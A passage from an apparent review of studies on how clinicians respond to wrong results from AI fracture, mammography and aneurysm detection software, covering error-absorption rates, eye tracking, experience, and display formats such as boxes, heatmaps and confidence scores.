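| Both wrong at first | Chances to absorb an error | Absorption rate | Chances to correct an error | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
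| 0% (no overlap) | 13.0% | 12% | 12.5% | 33% |
| 1.6% (independent) | 11.4% | 13% | 10.9% | 38% |
| 5.0% | 8.0% | 19% | 7.5% | 55% |
| 8.4% (greatest overlap) | 4.6% | 33% | 4.1% | 100% |

The calculation assumes that the residents abandoned correct answers only when the AI was wrong, and corrected wrong ones only when it was right. But a resident might look at the image again and abandon a correct diagnosis that the AI supported, which would make the true absorption rate lower. The AI might also find only one of two fractures, which counts as a wrong result, and so prompt the resident to search again and find both. If that happened often, the upper limit would be higher than 33%.

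Wrong results were probably easier to reject in this study than they would be in practice. Most of the AI's errors were false positives, and the software put a question mark beside 90% of its false-positive findings to show low confidence. The residents also had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's result, and Ziegner and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made them less willing to change it. All three residents are among the paper's authors, so they knew what the study was measuring.

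### Fewer absorbed errors in Berlin

The radiologists in training who outperformed BoneView in *A Prospective Approach to Integration of AI Fracture Detection Software in Radiographs* also wrote down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's result. Over five months of normal work at a Berlin hospital, they read 1,163 examinations this way and changed their diagnosis only 35 times. According to the results section, they correctly added 25 fractures, correctly withdrew 6 false alarms, and made 4 changes for the worse. The abstract counts 33 good changes instead of 31, which would leave 2 bad ones.

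A similar calculation gives an absorption rate of about 1% to 3% for the residents. BoneView was wrong in roughly 170 examinations, and the residents' first diagnosis was right in at least 122 of these. They abandoned that correct diagnosis in no more than 4.

The software's mistakes may explain part of the difference from Leipzig. About 70% of BoneView's errors in Berlin were false alarms, and the paper calls some of them "obvious mistakes", such as a box around the normal gap between two vertebrae. Missing boxes troubled the two residents more, and both said they sometimes felt unsure when they had diagnosed a fracture but the AI's result was negative.

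The two residents were radiologists in training who worked regular daytime hours, and both co-wrote the paper. The senior radiologist, whose report usually served as the reference standard, could also see the AI's result, so some AI errors that the residents accepted may have gone uncounted. The rate of 1% to 3% may therefore be too low, and it is weak evidence of how often a nurse practitioner working at night would accept a wrong result.

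### Radiologists and children with brittle bones

When an AI is more accurate than the clinicians using it, even those who follow it blindly will improve, so it is hard to tell good judgement from obedience. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* avoids this problem because its AI was less accurate than the clinicians who read the images. The children had osteogenesis imperfecta, a genetic disease that makes bones fragile. Repeated breaks and metal rods leave their bones looking unusual, and Milvue's software had no specific training on such patients.

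The researchers gathered 336 images from 107 examinations of 48 children at a London hospital. Two paediatric radiologists agreed on 206 fractures, of which 166 were already healing. Seven other radiologists (five consultants and two trainees) drew a box around every fracture they saw. They read all the images without AI, waited at least eight weeks, and read them again in a new order with the AI's boxes available. They received no clinical information or earlier images of the same child.

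| | Radiologists unaided | Radiologists with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations classified correctly | 83.4% | 90.7% | 74.8% |
| Images classified correctly | 84.6% | 91.6% | 82.1% |
| Fractures found, of 206 | 164.6 | 158.9 | 126 |
| False alarms | 58.6 | 36.4 | 62 |

With AI, the radiologists became more accurate but found fewer fractures. This is possible because an examination with a fracture counted as correct if the radiologist drew a box on any of its images, even in the wrong place. A radiologist who found one fracture and missed two others was still marked correct. The higher accuracy came mainly from fewer false alarms.

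In the second round, the average radiologist found 19.3 fractures that they had missed in the first, but missed 25.0 that they had found. The AI had not marked 16.3 of those 25.0. In one image of a 15-year-old's thigh with three fractures, the software marked none. In the first round, most radiologists found the fracture near the hip, and a few found the two near the knee. Some of those few no longer marked the fractures near the knee in the second round.

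The lack of an AI mark was a poor guide to which boxes to drop. Radiologists dropped 19.0 false alarms and 16.3 real fractures that they had boxed before and the AI had not marked. The AI's boxes were much more reliable. Of the 14.1 new boxes that radiologists added in agreement with the AI, 12.6 were correct.

The paper also lists 86 fractures and false alarms on which at least five of the seven radiologists, reading without the AI's help, disagreed with the AI. The radiologists were right about 76 of them, where the AI had missed 52 fractures and raised 24 false alarms. The AI was right about the other 10, and in most of these the radiologists had seen a fracture that was not there.

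That score of 88% overstates how accurate an individual radiologist is, because five people who agree are more likely to be right than one person. The published averages imply that a single radiologist who disagreed with the AI about a whole examination was right in about 63% to 67% of cases. The radiologist was still right more often than the AI in these disagreements, but should have accepted the AI's result in about a third of them. An emergency department usually has one first-line clinician, so the single-radiologist figure is more relevant there.

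### Changes that the AI did not cause

Radiologists who read the same image twice, weeks apart, sometimes change their answer even without AI. Suppose a radiologist would call a faint line a fracture 60% of the time. If it is a fracture and they find it in the first round, there is a 40% chance that they will miss it in the second. If the AI also missed it, the radiologist will seem to have adopted the AI's error, although the AI may have had no influence. For an obvious fracture that the radiologist would recognise 98% of the time, that chance is only 2%. Ordinary inconsistency is therefore greatest on difficult images, where the AI also tends to fail.

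The brittle bone study shows how large this effect can be. The average radiologist lost 25.0 fractures between rounds, including 8.7 that the AI had correctly marked, so following the software can't explain those 8.7 losses. The radiologists also corrected an average of 4.0 examinations that they and the AI had both got wrong at first, at least 45% of all such examinations. Agreement with the AI can't explain these corrections either, though the radiologists may have learned something from the first round.

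The published averages imply that radiologists reading with the AI missed about 8% to 10% of the fractures that they had found unaided if the AI marked them, and 22% to 32% if it did not. The gap suggests that radiologists overlooked some fractures because the AI had not marked them. But it is not a clean measure of the AI's influence. Fractures that the AI misses are probably fainter on average, so radiologists would have missed more of them anyway, and correct marks also protect against ordinary lapses.

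Counting whole examinations, the AI was wrong in 27 of the 107. The average radiologist was initially right in 18 to 23 of those 27 and switched to the AI's wrong answer in 3.4, an absorption rate of 15% to 19%. Some of those switches would have happened without AI.

To measure how many right answers become wrong because of AI, researchers could have a control group read the same images twice without it. If 18% of right answers became wrong in the AI group and 7% did in the control group, the AI would account for about 11 of the 18 percentage points. The study's researchers recommend adding such a group and having some radiologists use AI in the first round instead of the second.

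The Leipzig and Berlin studies largely avoid this problem because participants gave their two answers at most minutes apart. A smaller version of the problem remains, since anyone who looks at an X-ray twice may notice something new. Researchers could show a control group the same X-ray again without an AI result and ask whether they wanted to change their answer.

### How few studies report the response to wrong results

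Most fracture studies don't report the figures needed for any of these calculations. The review by Glinkowski and colleagues, which searched for studies up to March 2026, compared sensitivity, specificity, missed fractures, reading time and agreement between readers. Its listed outcomes don't include what readers did when the AI was wrong.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few studies that report accuracy separately for right and wrong AI outputs. The researchers recruited 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones online and gave each three examinations of the arm or hand, drawn from a set of 21. The AI had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of these 21. Participants first judged each image without AI help, then saw a coloured map of the areas that had influenced the AI, and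 finally saw its diagnosis with a percentage confidence.

| | Accuracy before AI | Accuracy after the AI's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, all participants | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| AI wrong, all participants | 62.3% | 57.5% |
| AI wrong, students | 59.0% | 49.4% |
| AI wrong, qualified radiographers | 68.6% | 64.3% |

When the AI was wrong, participants' accuracy fell 4.8 percentage points from 62.3%, so they gave up at least about 8% of their right answers. The true share could be higher, because some participants may also have changed wrong answers to right ones. The estimate is rough, since one figure covers single images and the other covers whole examinations. The drop could also be due to chance, because participants gave only 92 answers after a wrong AI result.

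Before seeing any AI output, these participants did better on the examinations that the AI got wrong than on those it got right. This is the opposite of the overlap in errors that seems likely in Leipzig, so researchers need to count shared errors instead of guessing how common they are. With only 21 examinations, the result may reflect the particular images more than a general pattern in how people and AI err.

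Other studies collected the data needed to measure how often clinicians accept or reject a wrong result, but published only the net effect. Huo and colleagues describe the ten X-rays on which their AI failed, including normal growth plates it marked as fractures and faint fractures it missed, but do not report how the five doctors responded to those errors. One senior radiologist's totals were identical with and without AI, which could mean that the radiologist changed no answers or made equal numbers of helpful and harmful changes. Bachmann and colleagues also report mainly average gains.

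Other studies, such as the French one by Duron and colleagues, don't allow this calculation because no clinician read the same X-ray both with and without AI. *AI-Assisted X-ray Fracture Detection in Residency Training* (Meetschen, Salhöfer and colleagues, 2024) used a similar design, in which four radiology residents in Essen each read 100 examinations with BoneView and a different 100 without it. Sensitivity was 58% without AI and 77% with it.

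Research outside medicine has the opposite gap. All 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed measured whether people relied on AI appropriately, and 20 recorded an answer before showing the AI's advice. But 20 of the 22 also used lay people or online crowd workers, often on tasks such as judging hotel reviews. In breast imaging, one experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?* tested radiologists with deliberately wrong suggestions and found far larger losses in accuracy than the fracture studies suggest.

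Researchers could close the gap for fractures with little extra work, because any study in which clinicians read the same X-rays with and without AI already contains the eight counts in the first table above. If they published these counts for each clinician, separately for X-rays with and without a fracture, anyone could calculate the absorption rate for missed fractures and for false alarms. The Leipzig totals combine the two, so we can't tell whether the residents' 75 lost answers were mostly missed fractures or false alarms.

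## Why clinicians accept wrong results: attention, confidence and experience

A clinician may accept a wrong AI result because they don't notice the error, or because they suspect one but trust the AI over their own judgement. Most of the detailed evidence on both comes from breast and brain imaging, so its figures don't transfer directly to fractures. In those studies, experienced readers were less likely than beginners to accept false alarms. But experience seems to help less when the AI misses something. Breast-screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience found 71% of one set of cancers on their own, but only 39% of the same cancers when they used an AI that had missed them.

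### From looking to deciding

Suppose the software misses a faint line across the scaphoid, so no box marks it on the doctor's screen. To catch the error, the doctor has to look at the scaphoid, notice the line, judge it to be a break, and keep to that judgement even though the AI disagrees. The patient's notes look the same whichever step fails. But advice to be sceptical when the AI disagrees would not help a doctor who never notices the line, because that doctor doesn't know there is a disagreement.

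Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, first described automation bias in aviation. They distinguish errors of commission, where someone acts on wrong advice, from errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the automation gave no warning. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* applies these terms to mammograms, where calling a normal mammogram malignant is an error of commission and missing a cancer is an error of omission. In an emergency department, a clinician makes an error of commission by putting a cast on a patient because the AI marked a normal growth plate as a fracture, and an error of omission by sending a patient home because the AI didn't mark a scaphoid fracture.

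Complacency, a related idea, means checking automation too little. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias and concluded that the two overlap, with attention central to both. Complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention, as they do for a first-line clinician with several patients waiting. It affects experts as well as beginners.

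*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) links wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency. This distinction is hard to apply to fracture software, because a negative result is also advice. A doctor who misses a scaphoid fracture after seeing a negative result may not have searched the image, or may have seen the fracture line but trusted the result instead. Counting missed fractures can't separate these explanations, so researchers also need to know where the doctor looked and how confident they were.

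### A box to inspect or a whole image to search

A clinician can check a false alarm by examining one marked spot, but has to search the whole image to find a fracture the AI missed. For a hand, that means checking 27 bones, usually from at least two angles.

That longer search also turns up an error less often. In the earlier example of 100 patients, the software marked 34, 7 of them wrongly, so a clinician who checked every box would find an error about one time in five. It left 66 unmarked, 3 of them wrongly, so a clinician searching all of those X-rays would find a missed fracture one time in 22. A clinician short of time therefore has a reason to cut back on searching unmarked X-rays, even though missing a fracture may do more harm than treating a false alarm.

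But some false alarms are hard to reject. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the second of two readers corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms on large, harmless calcium deposits (29 of 46), 46% of those on tiny deposits (81 of 177), and 21% of those on benign masses (9 of 42). Knowing where to look helps only if the reader can tell a harmless finding from a dangerous one. Fracture software also produces both easy and hard false alarms. A box around the normal gap between two vertebrae is easy to dismiss, but a beginner can mistake the growing end of a child's metatarsal for a fracture.

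People do not always handle false alarms better than misses. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, readers followed the AI in 70% of cases where it missed an abnormality and 76% of cases where it raised a false alarm. (The paper also reports that they rejected 30% of the false alarms, which would make the second figure 70%.) The readers were judging named findings, such as unequal heart chambers, so they may have known where to look even when the AI reported nothing. They were also much less accurate without AI, so they would probably have made many of these errors on their own.

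Results outside medicine vary too. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* describes a simulated baggage-screening task with an aid that was right 95% of the time. The experiment found no evidence that false alarms harm human performance more than misses do, although earlier research had suggested they do.

### What eye tracking shows

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of ten readers from the NHS breast-screening programme. The readers assessed 60 cases without AI, then again six weeks later with software made by Lunit. The software marked any area it scored 10 or higher on a suspicion scale from 0 to 100. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors: 14 cancers it had missed and 14 normal cases it had marked. The AI was right in the other 32 cases. Pathology or three years of follow-up confirmed which cases were cancers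 and which were normal.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity on the 14 cancers the AI missed | 71% | 39% |
| Specificity on the 14 normal cases the AI marked | 21% | 39% |
| Fixations per second on the missed cancer cases | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Length of each fixation on the false-alarm cases | 0.56 s | 0.54 s |

The first two rows are medians. A typical reader found 10 of the 14 missed cancers without AI but only 5 or 6 with it. This net loss of nearly half is well above the 12% to 33% absorption rate in Leipzig, though some of the loss may be ordinary inconsistency between two sessions.

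A fixation is a moment when the eye rests on one point. Readers made fewer fixations per second than before when the AI had missed a cancer, and their fixations were shorter when it had raised a false alarm. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* attributes the shorter fixations to the missed cancers, but the researchers' abstract reports them for the false alarms. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports that correct marks did not change how readers looked at the images.

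Taib and colleagues interpret the result for missed cancers as "reduced search effort and fewer pauses". But the change in gaze was small. Over 25 seconds, the median reading time for cases with no marks, it amounts to about 11 fixations instead of 12. The lost fixation could have been the one on the cancer. Readers may also have looked at the cancer as before but judged it harmless because the AI had not marked it. Researchers could test these two explanations by comparing how long each reader looked, in each round, at the cancers they found in the first and missed in the second.

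Oddly, the software's false alarms seem to have made readers more accurate. On their own, the readers cleared only 3 of the 14 normal cases, so these images misled people as well as the software. Low scores on the software's marks may have reassured the readers. On one normal mammogram, the software drew two marks scored at 35% and one at 10%. Six of the ten readers had wrongly marked that case without AI, and only two did so with it.

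Readers may also have become more reluctant to call anything suspicious in the second round, which would explain why they found fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms. The study cannot rule this out, because everyone read without AI first and no comparison group read twice without it. The fall from 71% to 39% is therefore good evidence that readers did worse when the AI missed a cancer, but weaker evidence of how much the AI contributed.

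AI can also change where people look when it is helping them. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers et al., 2025) found that radiologists using AI distinguished cancers from normal cases more accurately, and spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. HealthDay's *AI Support Improves Breast Cancer Detection Accuracy in Mammography* reports that time spent on the lesion rose from 4.4 to 5.4 seconds, while the share of the breast they fixated on fell from 11.1% to 9.5%. This focus is efficient when the AI marks the right places, but it takes attention away from any lesion the AI misses.

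Taib and colleagues suggest that manufacturers should concentrate on reducing missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false alarms anyway. They also warn against adding more marks, because median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more. These aims conflict if a manufacturer catches more cancers by lowering the cut-off for marking, since that also adds false alarms.

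### Confidence and giving way

Clinicians who do notice a disagreement with the AI have to weigh their confidence in their own reading against their trust in the system. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) set up conditions that favoured trust in the AI. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps to decide what happens to the patient next. The radiologists saw a suggested grade for each mammogram, supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

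| Experience with mammograms | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months on average | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 13 months on average | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| About 130 months on average | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The least experienced group rated their own grading skill at a median of 2 out of 10 and the AI's accuracy at 9 out of 10, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*. Given those beliefs, following the AI was sensible. The beliefs were wrong, but nothing in the first ten cases would have corrected them.

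Dratsch and colleagues never measured how the radiologists performed without any suggestion, so the drop from about 80% to 20% doesn't show how much damage wrong advice did, though it is often quoted that way. The 80% came from cases where the suggestion was correct. Suppose a beginner working alone would have graded half of the mammograms correctly. Wrong suggestions would then have lowered accuracy by 30 percentage points, not 60, and the remaining mistakes would have been shared errors, which the beginner would have made anyway.

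AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a newer experiment, by Pesapane and colleagues, with less extreme results. When the radiologists saw a manipulated, wrong AI output first, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36%). *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study of a computerised diagnostic system in which clinicians gave up correct decisions in only 6% of cases. That 6% is probably a share of all cases, not just those with wrong advice, so the gap between the two results may be smaller than it looks.

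Low confidence does not explain every change. The Leipzig residents mostly changed answers they had already doubted. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), however, most of the ratings that rose after a false alarm were for stretches of artery that the same reader had rated 1 without AI. The readers were looking for aneurysms, bulges in the arteries of the brain that can burst, on a scale from 1 (certainly no aneurysm) to 4 (certainly an aneurysm).

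The order of events may explain this. The Leipzig residents saw the AI's result just after committing to an answer. The readers in the aneurysm study gave their two ratings at least four weeks apart, and in the AI session they had to look at the AI's marks before the original scan, so they may never have formed a confident first impression for the AI to contradict.

Some clinicians follow an AI result that they don't believe. Two radiologists told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled to order follow-up for a marked finding, even if they doubted that it was an aneurysm, because of the possible legal consequences of ignoring it. Another reader said that marked findings unsettle the doctors who request the scans, so a radiologist who disagrees with the AI has to justify disagreeing. An emergency doctor who sends a patient home after the AI has marked a wrist fracture could face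 the same pressure. That doctor would have to justify agreeing with a negative result only if a missed fracture were found later.

Clinicians accept wrong results partly because of how people take advice in general. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. A junior doctor who defers to fracture software might also have deferred to a consultant who made the same mistake.

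### Whether experience protects

The aneurysm study is the clearest example of experience protecting clinicians from false alarms. Three junior radiology residents, three qualified radiologists and three qualified neuroradiologists each read 20 scans with and without AI. The AI raised a false alarm on ten of the scans, usually at a bend in an artery or a harmless widening where a small artery branches off. Each group therefore made 30 ratings of false alarms.

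| Readers | Rated "certainly no aneurysm" (without → with AI) | Recommended a follow-up MRI (without → with AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 19 → 7 of 30 | 9 → 21 |
| Qualified radiologists | 18 → 14 of 30 | 7 → 9 |
| Neuroradiologists | 19 → 19 of 30 | 8 → 6 |

Only the residents' changes were too large to put down to chance. But each group had only three people, so the study can't rule out a moderate effect on the qualified radiologists. A higher rating didn't always mean a wrong diagnosis, since moving from 1 to 2 only changes "certainly not" to "probably not". The residents' specificity fell from 81% to 66%, but that drop could be due to chance.

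They also had good reason to take the AI seriously, because they found 69% of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it. The neuroradiologists found 94% without it, so they had little to gain from trusting it, and they had more knowledge to help them reject its mistakes.

Dratsch and colleagues found a similar pattern when the AI suggested too high a grade. The least experienced group scored 4.0 on their measure of how far readers followed such suggestions, the middle group 2.4 and the most experienced 1.2. But even the most experienced radiologists graded fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, which surprised the researchers, Dratsch says in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. AuntMinnieEurope reports that junior readers in the experiment by Pesapane and colleagues followed wrong outputs in 41.7% of cases, and that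 senior readers did so in about one in six even when a heatmap showed what had influenced the AI.

The evidence that experience helps is much weaker for missed findings. The breast-screening readers in Taib and colleagues' study, who missed nearly half of the cancers they had found alone, were all experienced. The study included no beginners, who might have missed even more. Kim and colleagues did not test missed aneurysms, but they noticed that many of their readers assumed the maker had tuned the software to miss very little, and showed little concern about aneurysms it might have overlooked. False alarms did not change the neuroradiologists' ratings, but the neuroradiologists still spent 23% less time on each scan with AI.

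A plausible reason for the difference is that a mark in the wrong place prompts radiologists to use what they have learned from experience, such as what a harmless bend in an artery looks like. When the software misses something, there is no mark to prompt them. Even experienced radiologists still have to decide to search the whole scan, and they may see less need to when the software has already done so.

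Experience with a particular AI tool could even make clinicians more likely to accept its wrong results. Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist who wrote an editorial on the study by Taib and colleagues, warns that experienced readers who are used to good results may overlook a change in the AI's performance after a software update. The readers in that study had little experience with AI, so it doesn't show how they would behave after a year of mostly correct results. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* reports that studies of other kinds of technology conflict on whether experience reduces automation bias.

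In emergency departments, the first person to read an X-ray is often closer in image-reading skill to the residents in these studies than to the neuroradiologists. Years of practice may not improve that skill enough to match the neuroradiologists. A nurse practitioner can have 20 years' experience of treating injuries but little training in reading images, and skill at reading images probably helps a clinician reject a false alarm more than experience of treating injuries does.

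### How far the findings apply to fractures

All three main experiments contained far more AI errors than clinicians would see in an emergency department. The AI was wrong in 30% of the 40 test cases in Dratsch and colleagues' study, 47% of cases in Taib and colleagues' and 50% in Kim and colleagues', compared with 13% in Leipzig. Adding more errors doesn't automatically raise the absorption rate, because it counts only cases where the AI was wrong. Readers who noticed so many errors might even have become more cautious than clinicians whose software is usually right.

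How researchers chose the errors matters more. Taib and colleagues picked cancers that the software had missed. These may have been fainter than average, and readers are easier to sway on faint findings. The suggestions in Dratsch and colleagues' study did not come from a real AI system, so the researchers could attach wrong answers to easy images, whereas real software tends to fail on images that people also find hard.

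Although the opening run of ten correct suggestions looks equally artificial, as do the five correct AI findings that Kim and colleagues first showed their readers to build trust, an emergency doctor may develop the same trust without anyone arranging it. Fracture software that is right 87% of the time, as in Leipzig, has only about a one in four chance of getting its first ten results all correct. But a clinician loses trust only after learning of a mistake. In a department where definitive reports arrive days later and go to someone else, a new doctor could use the software for weeks and believe it had never been wrong.

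Fractures that the software misses should be easier for clinicians to catch than missed cancers in breast screening, at least in patients who can say where it hurts. Women who attend breast screening usually have no symptoms, so the reader has only the image to guide the search. A patient with a broken scaphoid can point to the pain, and a clinician who presses on the wrist and finds a tender spot knows where to look on the X-ray even when the software marks nothing. This would help less with a confused older patient or a toddler.

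Fractures are also much more common in emergency X-rays than cancers are in screening. Wolfe, a Harvard professor quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), puts the rate of cancer in North American screening at about 0.4% and points out that people miss more as a disease becomes rarer. In Taib and colleagues' test set, 40 of the 60 cases were cancers, so readers might miss even more in ordinary screening than in the experiment. Emergency clinicians may see a fracture in one of every three patients, which gives them more reason to keep looking.

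There is little direct evidence on where clinicians look when they read X-rays with AI. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study on chest X-rays, had three readers and used simulated marks, and its main analysis covered only correct marks. It can't show whether clinicians spend less time searching for a fracture that the AI has not marked, so the explanation based on attention remains an inference from mammography. The brittle bone study is consistent with that explanation, because radiologists dropped fractures more often when the AI had not marked them, but the researchers did not track eye movements.

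These experiments also lacked the stakes and interruptions of clinical work. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the readings in Dratsch and colleagues' study had no clinical consequences, and people may think harder before following a doubtful suggestion when a patient could suffer. However, the readers had only one task. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency arises when several tasks compete for attention, so an experiment without interruptions leaves out the condition most likely to produce it.

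## How display, explanations and reading order change reliance

Hospitals and manufacturers can change what clinicians see from an AI and when they see it. In one experiment on mammograms, adding a heatmap halved the share of wrong AI results that radiologists followed. But the radiologists always saw the heatmaps in their last session, so the experiment may overstate the benefit. Asking clinicians to record a diagnosis before they see the AI's result has a smaller effect, and it seems to make them follow the AI less even when it is right. Most of this evidence comes from chest X-rays and mammograms, so clinicians may respond differently to fracture software.

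### Boxes, and whether the result stays on file

Some AI tools only label an image normal or abnormal, without the box that fracture software draws. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) compared the two displays using invented AI results. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decided whether each patient needed a CT scan. Half the patients had lung cancer. The invented result was wrong for 12 patients, labelling four cancers as normal and eight healthy patients as abnormal. The researchers also varied whether the radiologists believed the AI's result would stay on file.

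| Session | Cancers missed when the AI missed them | False alarms when the AI raised one |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

With boxes, the radiologists' miss rate for cancers that the AI had missed fell from 33.0% to 20.7%, which is surprising because those X-rays had no box on them. The researchers suggest that boxes on other images saved effort, leaving more attention for the unmarked ones. But the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were seeing the same images for the fourth time and the same wrong results for the third. The analysis also covered only five radiologists, so the drop amounts to two or three readings out of 20.

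Deleting the result reduced false alarms by about two readings out of 40, and its effect on missed cancers could be due to chance. A real effect is plausible, because a radiologist who overrules a saved result leaves evidence of the disagreement. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study gave a similar reason for ordering follow-up scans they doubted were necessary. The experiment carried no real legal risk, so the effect could be larger in practice. But a hospital that deleted AI results would lose the evidence it needs to find out which errors its clinicians had accepted.

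A larger experiment gives less reason to think that boxes help people reject errors. In RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*, 220 physicians (132 radiologists and the rest in internal or emergency medicine) each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. Some saw a local explanation, which was a box around the area behind the AI's diagnosis. Others saw a global explanation, which was an image from a similar earlier case.

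When the AI's advice was right, physicians were correct 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with example images. When it was wrong, they were correct 23.6% of the time with boxes and 26.1% with example images, a difference that could be due to chance. Physicians who saw boxes also agreed with the AI faster, whether or not it was right. Like the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, this one had no unaided readings, so it could not measure how much harm the wrong advice did.

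### Heatmaps

In the 2025 experiment by Rainey and colleagues, radiographers and students first saw a heatmap for each image, showing what had influenced the AI, and then its verdict on the whole examination. When the AI was wrong, average accuracy fell by 3.5 percentage points after the heatmap and another 1.3 after the verdict. When the AI was right, the heatmap made no difference on average, while the verdict raised accuracy by 13.4 points.

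The heatmap seems to have caused most of the harm and none of the benefit. On examinations that showed an abnormality, accuracy fell from about 66% to 58% after participants saw the heatmap, too large a drop to attribute to chance, then rose to 72% after they saw the verdict. Some of the later gain may have come from extra views, because participants had seen every image of the examination by the time they received the verdict. Viewing conditions were also poor, with 40 of the 94 participants using a mobile phone and only three using a diagnostic screen.

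Students said the heatmap had changed their mind 23.5% of the time, compared with 14.3% for qualified radiographers. After the verdict, the figures were 32.7% and 19.3%. Although students reported changing their minds more often, the AI's feedback raised their accuracy slightly less when it was right (13.0 points, compared with 14.7 for qualified radiographers) and lowered it more when it was wrong.

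Specialists were much less willing to change their diagnosis. *Reporting radiographers’ interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 of the radiographers who write definitive reports. Each read 18 examinations of the arm, hand or shoulder, again seeing the plain images before the heatmaps and the AI's verdict. They said the AI would change their diagnosis in 2 of 216 responses and might change it in 35. They had little reason to change, since they completely disagreed with the verdict in only 23 responses. They were more critical of the heatmaps. In 66 of the 144 responses where they had seen an abnormality, they found no overlap between it and the heatmap.

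This second experiment can't show whether the specialists were right to keep their diagnoses, because the researchers had no independent reference standard and treated the participants' most common answer as the truth. If most of the radiographers made the same mistake as the AI, that mistake counted as correct.

The newest heatmap experiment had a much better result. AuntMinnieEurope reports that Pesapane and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, then with AI, then with AI and heatmaps. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's grades by one category. When the radiologists saw the AI's grade first, they followed 36.1% of the altered grades without heatmaps and 17.8% with them.

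As in the experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, the more helpful display came last. The artificial errors may also have been easier to spot than real ones. The researchers changed the grade but apparently kept the original model's heatmap, so a careful radiologist might have noticed that the two did not match. When real software makes a mistake, the heatmap and the result come from the same faulty calculation.

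*Fool Me Once?* (2024) compared written and visual explanations and found that they helped when the explanation and the AI's answer were both right or both wrong. A correct explanation beside a wrong answer misled people into agreeing with the AI. For example, software might report no fracture while its heatmap highlights the scaphoid, where the patient feels pain. The doctor could take the highlight as reassurance that the software had examined the right place.

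### Percentages and written reasons

Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* called heatmaps and confidence levels the most essential information an AI could give them. Explanations were associated with greater trust in four of the seven imaging studies reviewed in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust*. But measuring trust is a poor substitute for measuring decisions. Among the 12 reporting radiographers, trust in the AI rose with agreement with its heatmap but was unrelated to their willingness to change a diagnosis.

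A confidence percentage can help clinicians catch errors only if it tends to be lower when the AI is wrong. In the 2025 experiment by Rainey and colleagues, the AI was 99.3% confident when it missed an abnormality in one patient and 83.6% confident when it correctly found an abnormality in another patient. Participants always saw the percentage together with the verdict, so the results don't show what the percentage added.

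In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. The AI gave a confidence percentage for every finding and added a red triangle if the percentage was 60 or more. Eleven participants saw this output from the start, while the other eight saw it only after recording their own answers.

| AI confidence | Reported as present, AI shown at once | Reported as present, own answer first |
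|---|---|---|
| 55–59%, no triangle | 20% | 25% |
| 60–65%, triangle | 48% | 40% |

The eight who answered before seeing the AI's output hardly changed their answers afterwards, so their 15-point gap mostly reflects what was visible on the X-rays. Among those who saw the output from the start, the gap was 28 points. The extra 13 points are a rough estimate of the triangle's effect. The percentages on either side of the cut-off were almost the same, so showing them did not stop people from treating the cut-off as important. Fracture software that changes a dashed box to a solid one at 90% could have a similar effect.

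Written explanations are becoming relevant to fractures too, now that models such as the one Lee and colleagues tested can write reports. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 CT or MRI cases each. One group worked without AI, and the others received advice from GPT-4, now an old model, in one of three formats. Step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no AI. A plain answer improved it by 5.0 points and a ranked list of five possible diagnoses by 2.5, but both of these gains could be due to chance.

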